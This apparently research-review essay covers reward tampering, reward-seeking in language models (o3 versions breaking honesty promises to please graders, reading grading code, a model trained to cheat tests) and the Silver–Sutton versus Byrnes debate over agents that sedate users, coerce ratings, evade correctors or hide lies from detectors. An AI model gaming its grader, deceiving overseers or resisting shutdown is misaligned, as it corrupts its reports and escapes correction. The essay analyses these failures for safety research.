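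The result also fits Turner's argument better than it first seems to. These agents began by acting almost at random, so they pressed the button early and often, and the reward reinforced it. The agents that trained without a working reset ended up pressing it about once in 25,000 steps. If someone had switched the reset on at that point, those agents would rarely have encountered its effect. Metoyer didn't run that version, but it would be a good test of whether agents take up tampering only if it is rewarded during training.

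The search could not have protected the agents, because it never tested any candidate with the reset present. As Metoyer puts it, "A selection environment can only select against failures it contains". The obvious fix is to include the reset in the search, but the search might then select a less useful reward. Pressing the button on the first step gives a reward of a quarter of the sum of the weights, so the button stops being attractive only if that sum is zero or negative, but candidates with positive weights on pickups and doors tended to help most.

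### Models that try to work out what the grader wants

A language model can be given more direct control over its reward than a reset button provides. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had a 2-billion-parameter model answer questions, mostly about itself, and then name a number from 0 to 9 as its reward for each answer. The training rewarded the rating itself only for being a valid number, to avoid directly encouraging high ones. Sixty runs from the same starting model produced very different behaviour. Some models claimed human feelings, one produced strings of hyphenated words, and one learned to announce that its answer was complete, well structured and worth full marks. This was a toy project, and the models had no outside task to abandon, but it suggests that little constrains an agent's behaviour when its own opinion is the only reward.

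Metoyer's agents had no concept of reward. A large language model can have one, since it was trained on text about reinforcement learning and may be able to predict how a program will score its work. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes two things that people often confuse. Reward hacking means earning high reward through actions the designers didn't intend. Reward-seeking means reasoning about what would earn high reward and acting on the answer. A simulated boat that spins in circles to collect points is reward hacking, but it isn't reasoning about reward. A model that considers faking its test results, decides that a grader would catch it, and does the work properly is reward-seeking, even though it does what the designers intended.

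That second model looks perfectly well behaved, which makes reward-seeking hard to measure. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to expose it by changing what a model believes about its grader:

1. They generate thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, describing a world in which the grader prefers one thing and the model's users or developers prefer the opposite.
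2. They write a second set with the preferences swapped.
3. They train one copy of the model on each set.
4. They give both copies the same tasks and compare what they do.

The documents describe only what each party likes, not how AI models behave, so the copies have no example of AI behavior to imitate. The grader's preference must conflict with someone else's because, in early trials, a model that learned only one party's preference often inferred that everyone else shared it. Such a model could have followed the grader in an attempt to please the user.

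In a reasonable check of the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which model was which.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model has promised its supervisor to be honest and can finish the job only by breaking the promise. These are the rates at which it did so:

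| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case the model also believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite, so the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it thought would score well.

Across 14 programming evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader on matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use, also rose during training. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and leadership, the results changed comparatively little during training. The increase therefore seems specific to the grader, not just a result of later versions absorbing documents better.

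Another experiment connects the two things Meinke separates. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. Training a model to hack rewards apparently makes it more responsive to the grader's preferences in general.

It is unclear how far this extends beyond o3. The strength of the trend varied between evaluations, most of which involved code, where tests make it obvious that the work is being scored. In December 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reported an attempt to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training. The effect didn't appear. So reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking in a language model, but one failed replication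 is enough to doubt that it always does.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Turner's rubbish-grabbing rule works only in rooms with rubbish, so a model that also trains on writing code and booking flights needs a different rule for each task. The rule "work out what the grader wants and do that" is useful for all of them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that training may favour a single goal of this kind because it gets reinforced in more circumstances.

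A calculation with made-up numbers shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose that for each type of task, a specialised habit drives 99.9% of the model's behaviour and a general motive to please the grader drives 0.1%. Both earn full reward. Each round of training uses one type of task and doubles the strength of every motive that earned reward in it. There is enough computing power for 20 rounds, divided equally between the types. The general motive doubles in all 20 rounds, but each habit doubles only in the rounds for its own type of task.

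| Types of task | Rounds for each habit | Final share of the general motive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 10 | 51% |
| 4 | 5 | 97% |

Pleasing the grader never earned more reward than the habits did, but it spread because it had more chances to grow. Even if it had started out one-tenth as common, four types of task would still have brought it to 77%.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a more careful toy model. In that model, enough variety in training makes reward-seeking dominant by the end, however unlikely it was at the start, and the amount of variety required follows a simple scaling law. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues present a general mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during training. The framework quantifies the pressures behind these changes, so researchers can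 use the same terms to compare and test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

Varying the training environment is the standard remedy for a model that has learned the wrong goal. If a robot has learned to go right when it should go to the coin, moving the coin around during training will fix it. But this doesn't penalise a model that seeks reward, because it does whatever the grader rewards, wherever the coin is.

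The argument is weakest where it assumes that a motive strengthened in one kind of task carries over fully to the others. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) describes the carry-over as depending on how similar the tasks are. If scoring well with a code grader and scoring well with an essay grader are quite separate skills inside the model, the general motive loses its advantage over task-specific habits. Those habits may also work better on their own tasks, since a model that stops to think about its grader can guess wrong.

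The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses ideas from population genetics to predict how training changes behaviours, based on how common they are beforehand and how much the reward favours them. With a single constant fitted on one run, its equation for reward predicted the gains in separate reward components across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. This is some evidence that training acts like selection, but it doesn't test whether variety leads to reward-seeking.

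### When an agent is likely to tamper

An agent can tamper with its reward function, sensors or grader only if it has access to them. Removing that access prevents tampering however much the agent might gain from it, and is the only protection here that doesn't depend on guessing the agent's goals.

An agent that learns by trial and can affect its reward will learn to tamper with it if it discovers tampering during training and is rewarded quickly. It doesn't need to understand what it is doing, as Metoyer's agents show. Tampering is more likely when designers choose the reward function in a setting without the exploit, because they can't see there which reward functions encourage tampering. An agent that never encounters the exploit while learning is much safer, for the reason Turner gives.

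A reward-seeking model weakens that protection because it can search for exploits instead of finding them by chance. In some of the tests by Højmark and colleagues, versions of o3 searched for or read their grading program in up to a third of attempts. Reading a grader falls short of altering it, but a model that has learned to work out what its grader rewards could recognise an editable grading script as useful the first time it sees one.

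An agent that tampers with its reward may still do the task. If it can get a bounded reward of 0.64 by tampering and still earn more by solving the puzzle, it has reason to do both, provided it can find the solution without the reward to guide it. Its performance on the task suffers when it needed that guidance, as Metoyer's agents did, or when tampering yields unlimited reward and takes up time. Capping the reward addresses only the second problem.

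## Can people steer which signals an agent cares about?

Even an agent that can't alter its sensors or its reward function learns to pursue whatever that function measures, so somebody has to choose the measurements. Most people who want to get fitter couldn't write a formula for fitness. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose that the system choose the measurements based on what the user asks for, and correct its choice according to how satisfied the user is.

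Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of reinforcement learning agents, replied that this would fail once the agent became capable enough, because every choice open to the system would be bad. Byrnes would rather look for rewards that depend on what an agent is thinking as well as on what happens.

### Judging a cake by eating it

Developers often train language models on ratings from people who judge an answer before anybody has acted on it. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement, and argue that it limits what an agent can learn, because the agent can't discover strategies that its raters underrate. They want grounded rewards instead, which measure what happened afterwards and can still come from people. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it was good, whereas an expert who rates the recipe just by reading it is prejudging it.

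An agent could maximise any of many grounded signals, such as profit, exam results, energy use or carbon dioxide levels. Even if maximising one of them were enough to make an agent intelligent, it wouldn't make the agent useful to people who want different things. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest a neural network that takes the agent's interactions with the user and the world as input and outputs a single number as the reward. If the user asks for help with Spanish, the reward could be the user's exam results. If the user types "improve my fitness", it could combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken.

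The user's satisfaction then adjusts the network. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation on two levels but don't give an algorithm. In the simplest version, the network only sets a weight w for each signal:

```
reward       =  w₁ × fall in resting heart rate
              + w₂ × extra sleep
              + w₃ × extra steps

Lower level:    find the behaviour that earns the most reward,
                given the weights
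Upper level:    find the weights whose resulting behaviour
                satisfies the user most
```

This is the optimal reward problem again, with the user's satisfaction as the outer objective, except that the weights keep changing while the agent works.

Suppose the agent can recommend one of three plans, with these effects after a month:

| Plan | Fall in resting heart rate (beats per minute) | Extra sleep (hours a night) | Extra steps (thousands a day) | User's satisfaction (out of 10) |
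|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long walk before dawn every day | 2 | −1 | 8 | 3 |
| Three brisk walks a week and an earlier bedtime | 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 8 |
| More rest | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

If all the weights start at 1, the plans earn 9, 6.5 and 1, so the agent recommends walking before dawn. The user gets tired and gives it 3 out of 10. In response, the upper level raises the weight on sleep to 4 and lowers the one on steps to 0.5. The plans now earn 2, 6.5 and 4, so the agent switches to the brisk walks, and satisfaction rises to 8.

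The user never had to say how much an hour of sleep is worth in steps. The method also needs few ratings. If the tracker takes a reading every minute and the user gives one rating a week, the agent gets about 10,000 readings for each rating. Silver and Sutton hope this will let a little human data support a lot of autonomous learning.

### Stopping before the paperclips take over

In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips uses up the whole planet doing so. On a Google DeepMind podcast, in a passage quoted in Byrnes's critique, Silver argued that a system with an adjustable reward wouldn't get that far. Its overall goal would be to support human well-being, and it would understand people's signals of distress and happiness. Once it made so many paperclips that people became distressed, it would switch to pursuing a different combination of signals. Silver added that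 "an enormous amount of research" was still needed to make this safe.

Silver and Sutton compare this steering to the way people set goals for one another and change them when somebody games the system. They also expect the physical world to slow AI progress, since a drug trial takes time however clever the AI that designed the drug. But they acknowledge that agents pursuing long-term goals on their own give people fewer chances to step in, and that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

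The argument works well for mistakes like the walks before dawn. The harm was small, the user noticed it, and the agent couldn't stop the user from complaining. The argument is much weaker when any of these conditions is missing. People may not be distressed by damage they can't see, and by the time they notice it, it may be too late to undo.

### A step counter in a paint shaker

Byrnes accepts much of the essay, including the idea that powerful AI will learn mainly from experience. The critique, published in April 2025, is about the reward.

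An agent rewarded for the user's step count could attach their tracker to a paint shaker. One rewarded for the user's sleep could drug them. One rewarded for a combination of heart rate, sleep and steps could force the user to do cardio training forever and stop them from switching the agent off. An agent with five years to improve someone's Spanish exam results could copy itself, earn or steal money around the world, and use it to hire tutors or bribe whoever runs the exam.

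Human feedback is a signal too. If the agent is rewarded when the user is pleased, it can threaten the user into giving a good rating. If it is rewarded for fewer signs of distress, it can alter people so that they show fewer.

Byrnes then imagines the upper level choosing weights for a hundred signals, and calls the range of choices "a 100-dimensional snake pit". A clever method of choosing doesn't help if every possible set of weights leads to dangerous behaviour.

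The fitness example shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent becomes capable enough to carry out three more plans:

| Plan | Fall in resting heart rate | Extra sleep | Extra steps (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force the user to train all day | 12 | 0 | 20 |
| Sedate the user | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Put the tracker in a paint shaker | 0 | 0 | 40 |

With the corrected weights, these three plans earn 22, 16 and 20, while the brisk walks still earn 6.5. Lowering the weight on steps makes the paint shaker earn less, but the other two plans remain. No set of weights makes the walks earn the most, as long as none is negative and at least one is above zero. The walks lower the heart rate by a quarter as much as forced training does, add an eighth as much sleep as sedation, and add 0.075 times as many steps as the paint shaker. These fractions add up to 0.45, so the walks always earn less than half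 as much as the best of the three bad plans.

The network that Silver and Sutton propose could set rules as well as weights. For example, it could stop counting steps above 10,000, or give no reward for sleep if the user had asked not to be sedated. Byrnes expects the agent to find a way around each such rule, and challenges readers to propose a reward function that an agent couldn't game. The challenge is strong because nobody has a convincing answer, but it doesn't prove that every reward function can be gamed, and Byrnes suspects that there is one that can't.

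### Who is trying to please the user?

The essay leaves open what the agent itself maximises, and the risk is different in each case.

If the agent maximises the weighted signals and a separate process changes the weights, the agent does not value the user's rating for its own sake. But if it can foresee that a complaint will lead to new weights, it may have a reason to prevent the complaint. The can-collecting robot had the same reason to resist being switched to bottles.

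In a footnote, Silver and Sutton suggest another view, in which the user's feedback is the overall objective and the weighted signals only help the system achieve it. An agent like this would welcome better weights. But, as Byrnes objects, it would also have a reason to get good feedback by any means that worked, including threats.

Silver's argument depends on the system understanding people's distress, but a system can understand distress without minding it. Byrnes gives the example of seeing a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. An observer with no social instincts learns what Ahmed wants and that queueing is a way to get ice cream, but doesn't come to want Ahmed to have any or feel that people ought to queue. In the same way, an agent could become very good at predicting distress and use that skill only to avoid being corrected.

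Byrnes thinks people draw the wrong lesson on this point from today's language models. These models learn by predicting human text, so they pick up human behavior, including kindness. But a reinforcement learning agent that watches people learns only what people do. Whether it then acts kindly depends on its reward.

### Does the danger require long-range planning?

Gaming a signal takes very little ability. The agent that rode a bicycle in circles had no plan, nor did the agents that pressed a reset button and never learned their puzzle. But failures like these are easy to see, and the designers can change the reward and retrain the agent. Byrnes agrees that this works well today and will keep working for some time.

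According to Byrnes, steering stops working when the agent can plan around it. Someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed brings a packed lunch. Similarly, an agent that expects its programmers to switch it off might hide what it is doing or copy itself to another computer. So the more alarming half of the critique depends on an agent that can predict how people will react and carry out long plans in the real world.

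This only partly defends the proposal, because its agents are meant to plan like that. Silver and Sutton want them to pursue goals over months or years and find strategies that would never occur to a person. An agent rewarded only for the next hour's fitness would have less reason to take over anyone's life, but it would lose the ability Silver and Sutton care about most. Byrnes points out that other DeepMind researchers were studying a training technique called MONA partly to avoid long-term strategies that people can't follow.

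Continual learning helps more than the critique's examples suggest. In the comments below the critique, Byrnes says that an agent that wrongly expects a plan to be good will usually try it, get a low reward and stop. The exceptions are actions that can't be undone and situations the agent deliberately avoids, because the agent is never corrected. Silver and Byrnes therefore disagree mainly about how often these exceptions would arise for a capable agent before people fixed its reward.

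One commenter thought that companies would have to solve the problem to make money. If AIs doing research produced papers that looked good but were wrong, progress would stall until somebody found a reward the AIs couldn't game. Byrnes replied with the example of a reward button. An owner tells an agent to earn a billion dollars, waits until the money is in the bank, checks how the agent got it, and only then presses the button. An agent that could learn from such rare rewards would make its owner rich without caring about its owner, and the arrangement would last until the agent could seize the button.

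This answer is convincing for work with easily visible results, such as money in a bank account. But it doesn't work for research that people can be talked into believing, and Byrnes says this is true of AI safety research. So which of them is right could depend on the kind of work.

Another commenter doubted that an agent would learn to coerce people, because it would be too weak to do so while its values were forming, and any early attempt would bring bad feedback. Byrnes compared this to expecting a chess program to learn that losing its queen is bad and then never discover a queen sacrifice. The comparison is fair if the agent keeps exploring new strategies as it gets stronger, but less so if people stop its training or if it has learned to avoid anything that resembles coercion.

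Sutton replied to the critique on X in April 2025, and Byrnes responded there. The critique also objects to a talk in which Sutton asked why people feel threatened by AIs that "don't even exist yet". Byrnes answers that Sutton's own essay reasons about future agents in some detail, so people must be able to reason about their motives too. Sutton's public position didn't soften. According to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he told a conference in September 2025 that fear of AI was exaggerated and that some of those stoking it benefit from it.

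### Punishing lies, or punishing getting caught

Byrnes set out a research programme in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (December 2025). Byrnes points out that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning may devote a few paragraphs to what the reward function should be and the rest to how to maximise it. Yet the reward function is a tiny piece of code with a huge effect. For example, swapping +1 and −1 in a program that learns the board game Othello will make it very good at losing instead of winning.

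Byrnes illustrates the difficulty with two rules, "negative reward for lying" and "negative reward for getting caught lying". They have the same effect, even though the first sounds good and the second sounds bad, because the reward function can only penalize lies it detects.

Suppose a lie earns an agent a reward of 2, and a detected lie also brings a penalty of 10. If the reward function detects one lie in ten, a lie earns 2 − 0.1 × 10 = +1 on average, so the agent learns to lie. If it detects three in ten, a lie earns −1 on average, and the agent learns to lie only where the chance of detection is below one in five.

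Byrnes calls reward functions of this kind "behaviorist", because they depend only on what the agent does and what happens in the world. The alternative is a reward that also depends on the agent's thoughts:

behaviorist reward = R(what happens)

thought-dependent reward = R(what happens, what the agent is thinking)

Curiosity is a reward of the second kind, since prediction error depends on the agent's own model of the world. Byrnes believes that human social instincts also produce rewards of this kind. Someone who realises an hour later that a puzzling remark was a compliment feels pleased then, although only their thoughts have changed. People can also feel bad about a friend's suffering when the friend is far away.

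If part of the reward function could detect nine lies in ten from the agent's thoughts, the lie in the example would be worth 2 − 0.9 × 10 = −7, no matter how unlikely anyone else was to find out.

### Why closing your eyes doesn't get rid of a spider

It isn't obvious how a brain could have a reward that depends on its beliefs. Genes can build a simple detector for something that looks like a spider, but not for the belief that there is a spider behind the sofa, because every brain learns its own way of representing sofas and spiders. But if the punishment came only from seeing the spider, people would learn to avoid it by closing their eyes.

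Byrnes's hypothesis is that the brain trains a second detector, which works on thoughts. For compassion, it would go roughly like this:

1. Inborn circuits respond to signs that a person is present, such as a face or a voice.
2. While they respond, a learned detector is trained on whatever the brain is thinking at the time.
3. When nobody is there, the detector stops learning but goes on working.
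4. If a later thought resembles the thought of a person suffering, the detector triggers a negative reward.

The pause in step 3 is essential because without it, the detector would keep learning while nobody was there. It would learn that thoughts about absent people come without a face or a voice, and it would stop responding to them. People would then gradually learn that hurting an absent friend is fine.

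This mechanism is conjecture. Byrnes describes the work on social instincts as armchair hypothesising that needs experimental data, including maps of the brain's wiring. Neuroscientists even disagree about the、starting premise that the brain runs on something like reinforcement learning, though Byrnes says much of the dispute is about how broadly to define the term. Byrnes argues that some combination of rewards and upbringing must be able to produce people who are both very capable and kind, since such people exist, but doesn't claim to have a reward function that would make an AI safe.

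People are an awkward model, though, because they aren't reliably kind. Their rewards produce compassion and a sense of fairness, but also cruelty towards outsiders and a hunger for status. A reader commenting on Byrnes's critique asked why, if admiration is so rewarding, people don't form groups and admire each other all day. Byrnes suggested that admiration means less when it comes from someone who would admire us whatever we did. The same reader pointed out that trusting each new generation of people has been fairly safe because later generations could repair its mistakes, and that a powerful AI's mistakes might not be repairable. Byrnes defended the approach as perhaps the least bad of the plausible plans.

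An agent could also learn to think in ways that the detector misses. If it represented its lies so that the detector recognised only one in ten, lying would be worth +1 again. Byrnes accepts that people do something similar when they shut out others' suffering because it is too much to bear, but notes that most of them remain compassionate. It is too early to tell whether compassion would survive in a machine under constant pressure to earn more reward.

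Byrnes's approach gives users less to steer than the proposal by Silver and Sutton, whose system would find out what each user wants and reward the agent for that. Byrnes wants the agent to care about people before it receives any instructions. The two approaches could be combined, so that a fixed concern for people limits what an agent will do to raise a user's step count, but only if someone works out how to build that concern.

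### Learning to drive in a week

Both sides expect reinforcement learning agents, not language models, to lead in the end. Byrnes contrasts a person, who can learn to drive with a week's practice, with self-driving cars, which took dozens of experts 15 years and five billion dollars. If people learn like reinforcement learning agents, such agents should eventually be able to learn to drive with as little practice.

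Commenters objected that the comparison leaves out most of what a human learner starts with. A new driver has spent years moving around and watching other people drive. People have also been redesigning roads, signs and cars for human drivers for over a century, and tens of millions of people have died in the process. One commenter added that a blind person can't learn to drive safely on today's roads, for reasons unrelated to their reward function. These objections weaken the case that a better reward function would let machines learn as fast as people, but not the case that a bad one is dangerous.

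Another commenter thought the programme also mattered for language models. Developers already use reinforcement learning to select among the behaviours a model has learned from text, often with another model interpreting written principles to produce the reward. Few people study how different rewards of this kind would change the result.

The researchers who made the original proposal now have their own companies. Silver left Google DeepMind and runs Ineffable Intelligence in London, which raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026). In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, its investors Huang and Lin describe the aim as a "superlearner" that learns everything from the consequences of its own actions, without pre-training or imitation.

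If Byrnes is right, this would remove the main thing that makes today's models fairly decent, which is what they absorb from human text. The reward alone would then have to make an agent decent. In the WIRED interview *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver says that training in simulations will help, because researchers can watch how an agent treats others, including less intelligent ones. That would be a useful test, but Byrnes has warned that an agent may behave differently outside the simulation, for instance by being compassionate towards other AIs and indifferent to people.

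Sutton's company, Oak Lab, is working on the design in which an agent sets its own subproblems. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and co-founder Khurram Javed mostly discuss how to keep a network learning without overwriting what it knows. One of their methods gives every connection its own learning speed, and another keeps adding new random units. They hardly mention what the agent's reward should be. Sutton may also be less concerned than Silver about keeping agents steerable. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that in 2023 Sutton argued it might one day be desirable, and even necessary, to give advanced AI agents autonomy.

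In the Sequoia interview, Sutton estimates that fluent language is a fifth or a quarter of intelligence, and objects that a language model's weights never change while people are using it. Yet at the end of 2026 the most capable AI systems are still language models, and they have produced new mathematics, which Silver and Sutton had expected to be beyond the reach of systems trained on human data. Reinforcement learning plays a growing part in training these models, however, and one of the essay's own examples, the mathematics program AlphaProof, combined it with human data. AlphaProof started from about a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by trial and error.

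If combining human text with reinforcement learning remains the leading way to train agents, the reward will shape their behaviour less than Byrnes fears, because human text will already have supplied much of it. The reward will still have some effect. The later versions of o3 came from a model trained on human text, yet more reinforcement learning made them care more about satisfying their grader.
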